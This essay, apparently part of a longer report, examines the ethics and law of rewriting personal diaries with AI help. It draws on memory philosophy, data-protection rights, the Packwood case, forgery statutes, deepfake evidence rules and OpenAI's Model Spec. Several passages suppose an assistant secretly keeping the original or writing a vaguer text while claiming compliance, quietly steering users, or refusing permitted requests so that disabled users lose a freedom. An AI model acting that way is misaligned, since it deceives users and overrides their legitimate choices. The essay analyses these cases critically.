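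In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) take a position between these two. They leave the decision to the individual, provided the person doesn't harm others, or themselves in certain ways, and has no duty to keep the memory. In Science Focus' *Should we delete our memories?*, Sandberg gives the examples of witnesses and of political leaders who must answer for what they did. He has disabling trauma in mind when he considers accurate memory far less important than a chance to live a healthy life. That reason is much weaker in Ana's case, because she is ashamed but not ill. But it isn't obvious that she has any duty to remember how loud she was, unless other people will come to depend on her account.

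Erler (2010), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, examines what it would mean to be untrue to oneself by changing a memory. He discusses two versions of Lady Macbeth, one who erases the murder from her memory and one who remembers it but numbs her guilt. He also discusses Liz, whose classmates bullied her and never apologised. As a happy and successful adult, she takes a drug to dull the hurt and becomes willing to forgive them. Erler compares what three accounts of authenticity imply about these choices.

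| What makes a choice authentic | Lady Macbeth erases the memory | Lady Macbeth numbs her guilt | Liz numbs her hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person wants it wholeheartedly | Authentic | Authentic | Authentic |
| The person chooses freely and honestly | Inauthentic | Unclear | Authentic |
| The person stays true to who they are, where that is valuable (Erler's view) | Inauthentic | Inauthentic | Inauthentic |

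Erler's verdict on Liz is the hardest to accept. He agrees that forgiving the bullies would be reasonable, but objects that her resentment was also reasonable, that it was her own response, and that she had no compelling reason to replace it. Readers who are simply glad for Liz will probably prefer one of the other accounts.

Ana's edit is closest to the first Lady Macbeth's, although shouting at a sister is far less serious than murder. On the first account, the edit is unobjectionable if Ana wants it wholeheartedly, but someone who feels ashamed of shouting may well have mixed feelings about hiding it. On the second account, the edit is objectionable because she would come to believe something false about what she did. On Erler's own account, it matters that shame is a fitting response here. It reflects her concern for how she treats her sister, and the new entry would remove one of the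 things that might prompt that shame.

Erler, however, treats authenticity as a reason to leave a memory alone, but not always a duty. Other reasons can outweigh it, including relief from serious suffering, and he thinks it would be too harsh to demand truthful memories from every survivor of trauma. He also rejects a ban. That seems right for diaries as well. Ana has some reason to keep the entry honest, and its strength depends on what she would lose and what else she could do about her shame.

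*Memory Modification and Authenticity* (Leuenberger, 2022) distinguishes between what changes in a person and how the change comes about, so authenticity does not require Ana to remain a person who shouts. If a hypnotist makes someone dislike apples, the dislike is inauthentic even though apples were never central to who they are. By the same reasoning, Ana can authentically become calmer by noticing when she gets angry and asking for help earlier. The diary edit is a mixed case because Ana chooses it freely, which counts in its favour, but it leaves her knowing less about herself.

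Ana might also lose a better story she could have told. *Disembodied neurorights?* (2026) quotes researchers who warn that people who remove or dull bad memories may miss a "redemption sequence", in which something painful leads to something good. Ana has such a sequence if she shouts, apologises, and finally persuades her sister to share the weekends, but removing the shouting from the diary leaves the apology two pages later unexplained.

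A diary edit is much weaker than the interventions these philosophers had in mind, since it doesn't act directly on Ana's brain and she still remembers the quarrel the next morning. But it goes further than propranolol in one respect, because Ana's later self may have the facts wrong, whereas the man who saw the murder still knows what happened and loses only his horror at it.

### Finding out whether she means it

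None of this shows that anyone should overrule Ana, but they may still check that she knows what she is choosing. Mill described a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may grab him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If he knows about the danger and wants to take the risk, the bystander should let him go.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea into what he called soft paternalism. It allows others to interfere with a choice that endangers only the person making it if the choice isn't substantially voluntary, or until they can find out whether it is. Ignorance, pressure, intoxication and strong emotion can all make a choice less voluntary. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejected, allows interference even after the person has shown that they understand the choice and mean to make it.

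Feinberg gave the example of a patient who asks a doctor for a drug purely for pleasure. The doctor warns that it will do physical harm. If the patient replies that it won't, he is mistaken about the facts. If he accepts that it will but says the pleasure is worth it, he has made a judgement about his own life, which a doctor has no special authority to correct.

Ana might say "I'll always know I changed it", which is a factual prediction. Research on how people lose track of a memory's source gives her reason to doubt that she will still know in ten years, so if she is relying on that prediction, her choice is less informed than she thinks. She might instead say "I don't care what I believe about this when I'm 45", which is a judgement about her own life. In that case, a soft paternalist might advise her to wait until she is less upset, since she is asking on the morning after the quarrel,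 but would have few other grounds for objecting.

Feinberg holds that the more dangerous and irreversible a choice is, the more voluntary it must be. Ana's change to a single sentence, with the original saved elsewhere, needs hardly any checking. A request to overwrite three years of entries at four in the morning needs more, particularly if its tone suggests that the person is unwell. But a diarist who must explain herself every time she wants to change a line loses some of the privacy that makes a diary worth keeping.

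Soft paternalism assumes that the choice concerns only the chooser, and Parfit would disagree. He thought that people's autonomy doesn't entitle them to impose great harm on themselves for no good reason, and that others ought to prevent it, much as they would if the victim were someone else. He was writing, however, about great harm, such as a smoker's cancer. Falsifying years of medical or safety records might come close, but falsifying a diary entry about a raised voice in a kitchen wouldn't qualify.

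### Whether a helper is responsible too

Suppose Ana takes her request to Tom, a friend who writes well. The shopkeeper who sold her the diary didn't know what she would put in it, but Tom knows that the calm version is false and that it will go under last night's date, and he would choose the words himself. He has little to answer for if the edit wrongs no one, but if it does wrong someone, he shares some of the responsibility even though Ana asked him to write it.

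Tom would be more responsible for anything he added on his own. If he invents a cup that Ana sets down gently, and she later remembers the cup, he has misled her about something she never asked him to change. The same goes for an assistant that fills out a one-line request with invented detail. Whether an AI system can itself be blamed is disputed, but the people who decide how it behaves certainly can be.

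Mill thought that if people are free to do something, others must be free to advise them to do it. He was less sure about advisers who profit from the advice, such as the owner of a gambling house, and found arguments on both sides. A company that sells an AI assistant also profits when people use it. Carrying out Ana's request is still very different from running a gambling house, but an app that offered, unasked, to make last night's diary entry happier would be more like one.

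Ana's right to edit her diary doesn't oblige Tom to help. Her right protects her from people who would stop her, and Tom doesn't stop her by declining to write the sentence, which she can type herself in a minute. He would be stopping her if he took the laptop away or secretly restored the old entry. Erler suggests that doctors might refuse to alter memories for people like Liz, or at least try to discourage them. A doctor's refusal has more serious consequences than Tom's, because Liz can't write her own prescription, so if doctors may refuse, Tom surely may too.

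The case for refusing is also weaker because Ana could easily write the false sentence alone. Tom's refusal would do little to protect her later self, and he might mainly be avoiding a part in the deception. Refusing might help slightly if she then wrote the sentence herself, since she would probably remember inventing it better than she would remember reading his. But she came to a friend because she felt ashamed, and she may go away feeling worse.

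For some people, an assistant's refusal to help is nearly the same as preventing them from acting. A woman who is paralysed and dictates her diary to an assistant can't type the sentence herself. If the assistant refuses, she loses a freedom that every diarist with working hands still has. The assistant also has less claim to act like Tom, because she is using it as a pen. Refusals matter more when they are widespread, too. If one friend refuses, Ana can ask another, but a rule adopted by a few large companies would apply to nearly everyone who keeps a diary with an assistant's help.

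An assistant could also pretend to agree. It might tell Ana that it had replaced the entry while secretly keeping the original, or write a vaguer version than she asked for and present it as what she wanted. Her later self might be glad to find the old text. But the assistant would have deceived Ana when she made the request, without her consent, to protect her later self from deception.

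## When other people rely on the record

Ana's diary could change what her sister remembers, even though her sister was in the kitchen when it happened. When people who witnessed the same event talk about it, their memories tend to become more alike, which psychologists call memory conformity. Their shared version can include details that one of them got wrong or made up.

In *Memory conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, each with details that the other lacked. Some pairs discussed the crime before each person took a memory test alone, while others took the test without talking. Of those who had talked, 71% later recalled things they had only heard from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more susceptible than people aged 18 to 30.

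A witness might repeat a partner's detail to avoid an argument, because the partner seems more likely to be right, or because the witness has formed a memory of it. Ana's sister might likewise let the calm version pass to keep the peace, trust an entry dated that night over her own memory, or start to picture Ana speaking quietly. Being close to Ana may not protect her, since intimate couples seem to pick up more false memories from each other than strangers do.

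However, Gabbert and colleagues tested conversations, not diaries, and the partners supplied details the other person had not seen. Ana's sister heard the shouting, so she would probably resist the claim that there was none. But she might accept something she hadn't noticed, such as the cup Ana sets down in the assistant's version.

Researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, note that memory conformity often matters little in everyday life but can have serious consequences when witnesses talk to each other before giving statements to police. Police may then think that one witness has confirmed what another saw. If both sisters describe a calm evening, a relative or a judge could easily treat their accounts as independent, although both come from one sentence that Ana asked an assistant to write.

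### Family archives

People who weren't present at an event have no memory of their own to compare with the record. Grandchildren and people researching a family's history are usually in this position.

In *AI-Altered Family Photos*, a podcast episode for genealogists, Taylor (2026) interviews a professional genealogist who discovered that a stranger had used AI to dramatically alter photos of her grandparents and had uploaded the results to Find a Grave, a website that collects burial information. They also discuss altered photos on the genealogy sites FamilySearch and Ancestry, and historical documents that people have fabricated with AI. The episode doesn't show how common any of this is. The genealogist was also better placed to notice the changes than a distant cousin would have been, because the photos showed her own grandparents.

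The stranger may only have wanted clearer portraits, but copying can make an altered picture seem more trustworthy. Once several relatives have added it to their family trees, a researcher who finds it in four places may think four people have confirmed it.

Taylor and her guest recommend protecting the originals and clearly labelling images that AI has made or enhanced. The same precautions would help with diaries. Historians are used to diarists who flatter themselves, and even a biased entry is evidence of how its writer saw things that day. Ana's new entry would mislead her descendants about how she saw things that day if they thought she wrote it that night.

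### Records that other people keep

Ana can change her own diary, but other people also keep records about her. Suppose an agency carer was in her father's house that evening and wrote in the agency's file that one of the daughters had shouted. Ana can't change that file herself. She has to ask the agency, and many countries give her a legal right to have errors corrected.

In the European Union, that right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own.

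If the carer mixed up the sisters and Ana was the quiet one, she can have the note corrected. If Ana did shout, Article 16 gives her no right to a note describing her as calm. She might be able to add that she had looked after her father alone all weekend, if the note is incomplete without it.

Whether a record is accurate also depends on its purpose. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case brought by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam and wanted to see his answers. The court held that the answers were his personal data, but that he could not use the right of correction to replace wrong answers with right ones. The exam was meant to measure what he knew that day, so an accurate record had to include his mistakes. The judgment applied an earlier EU law with a similar right of correction. By the same reasoning, Ana's original entry can be an accurate record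 of what she thought that night even if she later decides she was unfair to her sister.

The GDPR doesn't apply to people's use of personal data for purely personal or household activities, so Ana's sister can't use Article 16 to make Ana correct a private diary in which her sister now seems to burst into tears for no reason. But Ana could lose this exemption by publishing the diary. In 2003 the Court of Justice held that the equivalent exemption in the earlier law didn't cover Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put information about her colleagues on a public web page. The exemption also doesn't cover the company whose app stores Ana's diary.

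In the United States, a federal health-privacy rule, 45 CFR 164.526, lets patients ask most doctors, hospitals and health insurers to amend their records. Whoever receives the request normally has 60 days to respond, and can take up to 30 more if they explain the delay. They may refuse if the record is accurate and complete. They may also refuse if another organisation created the record, unless the patient has reason to think that organisation is no longer available to change it.

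If the provider agrees, it must identify the affected records and attach the amendment or a link to it. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must attach to the disputed record and include in later disclosures of it. The provider can add a rebuttal. Both procedures annotate the record, since the rule doesn't require anyone to delete the original. They also let someone other than the patient check the claim, which doesn't happen when Ana rewrites her diary.

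The two kinds of record can overlap. If a patient gives a doctor a copy of a home symptom log, the copy may become part of the medical record. If the patient later changes the log on their phone, the doctor's copy won't change, and anyone who compares the two will want to know why they differ.

### How a private diary becomes evidence

A diary may have to be disclosed in legal proceedings even if its owner wrote it only for herself. In US federal civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other unless they are privileged, as confidential communications with a lawyer can be, or producing them would be disproportionate to the needs of the case. In many civil cases in England and Wales, parties must disclose relevant documents that harm their own case as well as those that help it.

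If the sisters go to court over their father's estate, Ana may have to hand over the diary, any earlier versions the app has saved, and the chat in which she asked an assistant to remove the shouting. Once she expects a lawsuit, she generally has to preserve all of this, and a court can penalise her for destroying it.

American courts also restrict how lawyers can use a diary at trial. The rule against hearsay generally excludes statements made outside court if a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true. It doesn't stop the sister's lawyer from using Ana's own words against her. Ana would usually need an exception to use her diary in her own favour, and Federal Rule of Evidence 803(5) provides one for recorded recollections. Many states have similar rules. The federal exception has three conditions:

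- The record concerns something the witness once knew but can no longer remember well enough to testify about fully and accurately.
- The witness made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory.
- The record accurately reflects what the witness knew.

If the judge admits the record, Ana's lawyer can read it aloud, but only the opposing side can have it accepted as an exhibit for the jury to examine.

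A diary is most useful under this rule when its owner has forgotten the events, which is also when a false entry is hardest to detect. Ten years later, Ana's false entry would meet the first condition because she no longer remembers the evening, and the second because she changed it the next morning. It would fail the third because she knew when she changed it that she had shouted. But the court might have little besides her word on that point, and if she had forgotten asking for the edit, she could sincerely swear that she always wrote down what happened.

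### Senator Packwood's diaries

Bob Packwood, a US senator from Oregon, kept a detailed diary from 1969 until 1993. He dictated it onto tapes, which his former secretary, Cathy Cormack, typed up. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Resolution for Disciplinary Action* (1995) describes what happened to the diary after December 1992, when the committee began investigating allegations that Packwood had made unwanted sexual advances to women.

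The committee learned during Packwood's testimony in October 1993 that his diaries contained relevant material. Its staff read several thousand pages of the earlier volumes, but Packwood stopped cooperating after they found evidence of possible misconduct involving jobs for his wife. The committee subpoenaed the diaries, and the Senate voted 94 to 6 to enforce the subpoena in court. Cormack then told investigators that Packwood had mentioned a possible subpoena when he took back some untyped tapes, and that the tapes seemed different when he returned them. He had later confirmed to her that he had changed them.

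Packwood had copied the original tapes, altered the copies and given them to Cormack to type. He kept the originals, and after a long court battle the committee could compare them with her transcript. In one original entry from March 1992, Packwood described another senator promising $100,000 for party activities that they knew would benefit Packwood's campaign. He added that what they had said in the room would be "enough to convict us all of something". The transcript instead described an ordinary, inconclusive argument about party funding. In an entry from August 1993, Packwood replaced a question about whether a witness had lied with a statement that he and his staff had never intended to intimidate anyone.

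Packwood said he had feared leaks to the press and filled the gaps on the tapes out of a habit of dictating. He also said some original entries were jokes or mistakes, and that the other senator had never spoken the words in the diary. The committee's lawyers didn't accept that fear of the press was his only motive. He could have deleted embarrassing passages without inventing better ones, and many of the changes concerned matters the committee was investigating or might investigate. He had also left equally embarrassing entries from earlier years alone.

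Packwood claimed that he was correcting mistakes, and a diarist can be wrong. The lawyers agreed that the diary might not always describe events accurately, but they considered it reliable evidence of how he had seen those events at the time. He had also arranged to leave it to a historical trust. If he had wanted to correct an error about the campaign money, he could have kept the original entry and added a dated comment. Instead, he let his own lawyers receive transcripts without telling them that he had altered the tapes.

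Packwood testified that it had never occurred to him that what he dictated was "forever frozen in time". People may ordinarily revise their own diaries, but once he knew about the investigation, he had a duty not to alter material that might be relevant to it. He also argued that the committee had not been misled, because it eventually received the original tapes. The committee's lawyers replied that any misconduct occurred when he created the second version or destroyed evidence, whether or not the original survived.

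Because Cormack typed the diary, it was harder to establish who was responsible for the changes. She had skipped some passages to save time, with Packwood's permission, and he claimed that she had made 99% of the changes, including deletions. The two of them had erased the altered tapes that might have settled the question, some after the subpoena. An assistant that adds its own details to a diary could create the same uncertainty, and the chat might be the only way to tell which changes the diarist had asked for.

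The committee found that Packwood had broken 18 U.S.C. 1505, a federal law against corruptly obstructing inquiries by Congress. It unanimously recommended expelling him for the obstruction, the sexual misconduct and the job offers for his wife, and it referred the evidence of obstruction to the Justice Department. He announced his resignation the next day, according to The 1995 Blog's *20 years on remembering the senator who quit in disgrace* (2015). The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that committee chairman Mitch McConnell and others considered the altered diaries the most offensive charge.

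### When changing a diary is a crime

Congress passed another law on falsifying records, 18 U.S.C. 1519, in 2002. It carries a sentence of up to 20 years. For someone who changes a diary, the offence has three main elements:

- The person knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record, or makes a false entry in it.
- They intend to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation or the proper administration of a matter.
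- The matter is a federal bankruptcy case or falls within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency.

The investigation or claim doesn't have to exist yet, because the law also covers changes that someone makes in contemplation of such a matter.

Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, a person in England, Wales or Northern Ireland commits forgery by making a false "instrument", which includes any document and any disc or other device that stores information. The maker must intend somebody to accept it as genuine and so act, or fail to act, to that person's own or someone else's prejudice. Prejudice includes losing money or property, and can include the effect of a false document on someone carrying out an official duty. Using a false instrument is a separate offence, whoever made it, if the user knows or believes that it is false and has the same intention. Either offence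 can lead to ten years in prison.

"False" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. To be a forgery, a document must be false about itself, for example about who made it or when, so lies in its contents are not enough. If Ana writes "I kept my voice down" tonight and dates it tonight, she has falsified her diary in this report's sense but has not made a false instrument. If she dates it last night, as though she had written it then, the document is false about when she made it, but she commits forgery only if she also intends to induce someone to rely on it to somebody's prejudice.

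The table applies both laws to four acts.

| Act | US law, section 1519 | Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana rewrites last night's entry only for herself | No offence, because she does not intend to influence an official matter | No forgery, because she does not intend anyone to act on it |
| A claimant alters a symptom diary to win disability benefits | An offence if a federal agency handles the claim | Forgery if the diary is also false about when or how the claimant wrote it |
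| A parent backdates an entry for a custody hearing | Usually outside this law, because state courts decide custody | Forgery if the parent intends the court to rely on the false date |
| Someone rewrites an entry before any dispute and later produces it as genuine | The rewrite is no offence, but hiding the original later could be | The rewrite is not forgery, but knowingly using it could be an offence |

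Ana's private rewrite falls outside both laws because of her purpose, so a different purpose could change that. If her sister had threatened to see a lawyer that night, Ana might have been making the same request to prepare evidence, and an assistant couldn't necessarily tell from the wording.

The symptom diary is easier to misjudge. Someone seeking US Social Security disability benefits may forget to fill in a few days and reconstruct them later. If they mark those entries as written afterwards, the agency can decide how much weight to give them. But if they change good days to bad ones to win the claim, they have the intent that section 1519 requires, even if they haven't applied yet. In Britain, exaggerating pain in an entry written on its stated date would not be forgery, though using it to obtain money could be fraud. Writing three months of supposedly daily entries in one afternoon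 would make the diary false about itself, because it would misstate when the entries were written.

For the custody hearing, American state law matters more than section 1519. California's Penal Code, for example, makes it a crime to prepare a false or "ante-dated" record intending to produce it as genuine in a legal proceeding for a fraudulent or deceitful purpose. A backdated entry may still break this law even if everything it describes happened, because the date would lead the judge to believe that the parent recorded it at the time, before there was a hearing to win. The parent could make the same allegations without that deception in an entry with today's date, headed "What I remember about the weekend of 3 May".

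Someone who rewrote an entry years before a dispute had no case to influence at the time. If they remember the change and still present the entry in court as the original, they could be guilty of using a false instrument in Britain. In the United States, testifying that the entry is accurate could be perjury. If they have forgotten the change, they don't know the entry is false, so they lack the guilty state of mind. The other side may then lose property or time with a child because of the false record, even though nobody has committed a crime.

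### AI-made evidence in court

Courts have begun to deal with false evidence made with AI, mostly videos and images rather than diaries. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs represented themselves and asked Judge Victoria Kolakowski to rule in their favour without a trial. She suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

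Two of the videos seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas. The judge compared them with another video that appeared to show the real woman, and found that the accent, gestures and facial expressions did not match. The supposed witness spoke in a monotone, and her mouth movements did not fit her words. In another exhibit, someone had inserted a man in colour into a black-and-white image from a doorbell camera. EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, reports that one plaintiff told the court in June 2025 that some witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable.

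Kolakowski dismissed the case permanently on 9 September 2025, and TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* reports that she refused to reconsider in early November. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them. The case shows that a judge can catch a clumsy fake, but it gives less assurance that a judge would catch a good one, or a rewritten diary entry, which has no face or voice to reveal the change.

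The file's history may help instead. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules for US federal courts, included press reports on detecting fakes in its documents for a May 2026 meeting. In *Mendones*, data attached to one video indicated that an iPhone 6 had recorded it, but the plaintiffs' account required an iPhone 15 or later. The forensic examiner Lars Daniel recommends examining the original device, where backups, creation times and neighbouring files can support or contradict a disputed item. For Ana's diary, an old backup could reveal the change even if the current entry looked genuine. Daniel also mentions a claimant who supported a disability claim with a completely fabricated video of an online medical appointment.

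Suspicion of AI can also lead a court to exclude evidence that may be genuine. The advisory committee's documents describe *Matter of M.S.*, a family-court case that New York's highest court decided four to three in February 2026. The evidence included videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority held that nobody had adequately shown that the videos were authentic, partly because someone with technical skills had had custody of them. It was not enough that the rooms and furniture matched the real home, because a fake can combine real surroundings with false actions. The dissenting judges objected that nobody had presented evidence of fabrication, and feared that a party could now challenge any video just by suggesting that it was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI).

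Other courts have been less willing to accept unsupported claims that evidence is fake. In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa appeals court upheld the use of a video in a sexual-abuse prosecution because the defendant had offered only speculation that it was fake. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal court in Virginia accepted a disputed phone recording after a witness recognised the speaker's voice. Daniel Capra, the law professor who advises the committee, considers recognition by a witness too weak a test when AI can imitate a voice well enough to fool people who know it.

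Under the current Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the party presenting an item usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is what the party says it is. Ana's testimony that the diary is hers and that she wrote the entry that night could be enough. The judge or jury can still disbelieve what the entry says.

The advisory committee has drafted a stricter rule for suspected AI fakes, Rule 901(c), but has not proposed adopting it. Under the draft, described in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), someone who challenged an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated at least part of it. The party relying on the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The first requirement addresses the New York dissenters' concern, and the second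 would make a credible suspicion harder to overcome than it is now.

The committee is keeping the draft in reserve partly because few federal judges have faced the problem. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reports that the committee considered a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, in which only 15 respondents said they had dealt with deepfake issues. Most respondents still favoured a rule. Capra had warned that the draft could not take effect before December 2028, even if the committee approved it for public comment in spring 2026. The committee instead planned to consult technical and legal experts at a symposium in the autumn, which Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* lists for October 2026.

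A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as an AI system's conclusion, presented in a malpractice case, that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. If no expert testified about the conclusion, it would have to meet reliability standards like those for expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* notes that the rule would not help with deepfakes whose makers deny using AI. After public comment, the committee revised the proposal but did not recommend adopting it. In June 2026, the committee above it also decided to wait. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

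Rule 707 would have little bearing on Ana's diary, but the draft Rule 901(c) could apply, because the draft's definition of AI-generated content includes text. A backup of the original entry or the chat with the assistant might be enough for Ana's sister to start an inquiry, but pointing out that diaries are easy to fake would not be. Under the draft's explanatory note, Ana's word that the diary is genuine would then not ordinarily be enough, because a witness can sincerely believe that a fake is genuine. If Ana had made the same change by hand, the draft rule would not apply, and the court would use the ordinary, easier test.

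## What published rules for AI models imply

A judge may not see Ana's diary until years after she changed it, if ever, but the company behind her assistant can decide in advance how the assistant will respond to her request. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long published descriptions of how the companies want their models to behave. AI companies also publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a product. The Model Spec is the most useful of these for Ana's case because it consists largely of separate rules that can be applied to her request one at a time.

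### Whose instructions count

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules, which only OpenAI can write and nobody can override, rank highest. OpenAI's system-level rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and a user can override them without saying so. For example, someone who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. OpenAI prefers to put as many of its instructions as possible at this level to avoid being paternalistic.

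This ranking affects Ana before anyone considers honesty. If the developer of a journal app instructs the model never to alter past entries, the model should follow that instruction even if Ana objects. Her own earlier wishes carry less weight. If she once wrote "Never let me soften these entries" on the diary's opening page, that sentence has no authority over the assistant by default, because the assistant is reading it in a file. Even if she had typed it into the chat, a later instruction from her would replace it. The assistant therefore follows Ana's current instructions over last year's, and it has no instructions yet from Ana at 45.

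OpenAI published the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. But several smaller changes matter for diaries.

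The most relevant rule concerns requests that people may later regret. OpenAI's example is an angry email. GPT may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. GPT could therefore mention to Ana that in ten years she may not remember changing the entry. If she still wants the change, it shouldn't refuse on the grounds that a wiser Ana would decide against it.

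OpenAI also added guidance on using context, including memories from earlier conversations, to work out what a user wants. GPT still wouldn't have to follow the sentence on the diary's opening page, but that sentence would be evidence that Ana has mixed feelings about this sort of edit, so GPT would have a reason to check with her.

In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that the assistant should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If Ana asks an assistant connected to her journal to "fix last night's entry", she may not have thought about losing the original, so the assistant should warn her or keep a copy. Mowshowitz reports that the new version moves this principle from root to user level, so Ana can explicitly waive it. This may make little practical difference, since users could already approve such side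 effects, but it confirms that she can have the original overwritten if she knows she is asking for that.

### Ana's diary and the disability claim

The 2025 version begins its general principles with the user's freedom. OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and wants to maximise their autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. On this principle alone, the assistant should write Ana's sentence without a lecture. It should also help a claimant change the good days in a symptom diary to bad ones, unless another rule forbids it.

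The rule against facilitating illicit behaviour does forbid helping to falsify a diary for a benefits claim, provided the assistant can tell what the change is for. Suppose the claimant writes, "Make Tuesday and Thursday days when I couldn't get out of bed, because the benefits office wants to see more bad days." The claimant has stated the purpose, so the assistant should decline, even though it would write the same sentence for a novelist. Ana's private edit breaks neither of the laws on false records discussed earlier, so this rule gives the assistant no reason to refuse her.

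If the claimant stops after "out of bed", the request could come from someone correcting a mistake, writing fiction or preparing a fraud. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume good intentions when a user's intent is unclear. It should generally respond to an acceptable reading of the request, and the obvious one here is a correction. A claimant can therefore get help that would have been refused simply by not explaining the plan. The new guidance on context may reduce this weakness, since a half-completed benefits form earlier in the conversation would make an innocent reading harder to defend. Some claimants are also sincere. Someone in constant pain may have come to believe that Tuesday was as bad as the rest of the week, and changing the log would then be a mistaken correction.

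OpenAI also wants the assistant to comply with creative requests, and a short scene in which a tired woman keeps her temper is harmless. But if Ana says, "Write a scene where I stay calm, then save it as last night's entry," only the first half of her request is creative. The assistant can write the scene under this rule, but it still has to decide under the other rules what to do about saving it. The claimant could also present a false record as fiction by asking for "a story about someone with my symptoms" in the form of a dated log.

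The assistant must also not steer the user toward its own agenda, even if that agenda is to protect the truth. If it disapproved of false diaries and quietly wrote Ana a vaguer sentence than she had asked for, it would be steering her. Telling her once that the new text will replace the old one would not be steering, because it gives her a useful fact and leaves the choice to her. Repeating the warning until she gives up would be closer to steering. The rule also covers pressure to falsify, such as offering to brighten every sad entry to keep her using the app.

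OpenAI added the rule on ungrounded beliefs in the October 2025 version, when it extended its section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under the rule, the assistant should acknowledge a distressed person's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. This fits the earlier example of the person who wants to delete "maybe I dreamt it" from an entry about a neighbour in the flat. The assistant could acknowledge how frightening the night was but decline to turn the entry into a confident report. The rule doesn't fit Ana's case, because she knows that she shouted and so holds no ungrounded belief.

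The rule protects someone who already believes the false version but not someone who may come to believe it, which is an awkward result. OpenAI had good reason to start with people who are in distress during the conversation. But if Ana ever forms a false belief, she will probably do so years later, while reading alone.

The same rule could matter for the symptom diary. If the claimant writes that the benefits office is secretly lowering the pain scores at night and asks the assistant to restore the "real" numbers, the request may be a sign of illness rather than fraud. Accusing the claimant of dishonesty would be wrong and unkind, but raising the scores would add false evidence for a belief that may be frightening them.

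### Requests from teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. The assistant should refuse to help with dangerous activities or with efforts to conceal harm. OpenAI says the assistant should favour early intervention when there is a credible risk, offer safer alternatives, and encourage the teenager to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults. An August 2026 update clarified how the model should relate to teenagers. It also covered how the model should handle false or unsupported premises with users in general.

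A 15-year-old who shouted at her sister could probably get the same help as Ana, because a quarrel is not the kind of harm these principles are about. But if she has written that she stopped eating and wants the entry to describe normal lunches before her mother reads it, the assistant should decline, because the edit would hide harm from the person best placed to notice it. The assistant should also ask how she is and help her think about whom to tell.

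Other teenagers have good reasons to hide what they write. A 16-year-old may want to change an entry about his boyfriend to describe a girlfriend, because he fears that his parents would throw him out. He isn't hiding harm, and his parents might hurt him if they read the truth, so it would be dangerous for an assistant to apply the principle about involving parents mechanically. OpenAI's wording leaves room for "other trusted adults", and he could also protect himself by moving the entry somewhere private without falsifying it.

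### The rule against asking about intent

Under OpenAI's 2025 spec, the assistant must never ask about users' intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI's note on the October 2026 version, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, mentions adjusted defaults but not the removal of this rule.

An assistant has good reasons not to ask, "Is this for an official claim?" It can't check the answer, and a benefit cheat will say no. The question would mostly inconvenience honest people, who would have to justify themselves to a machine. Ana is already ashamed, and she might reasonably resent having to explain who will read her diary.

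Whether to help with a personal record often depends on why someone is asking, because the claimant's request about Tuesday would be worded the same whatever its purpose.

Other ambiguous requests are easier to handle because the assistant can vary how much it reveals. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a training method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. In its example, a person asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. The model learns to give the most helpful answer that is still safe, instead of guessing the person's intent and then either helping fully or refusing. It might explain the general principle and leave out exact figures.

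That method is of little use in Ana's case. "I kept my voice down" contains no dangerous detail for the assistant to leave out, because any harm depends on where she puts the sentence and who later believes it. But the assistant can vary how it helps. It might ask, "Should I add this as a note under the original, save it as a separate piece, or replace the old text?"

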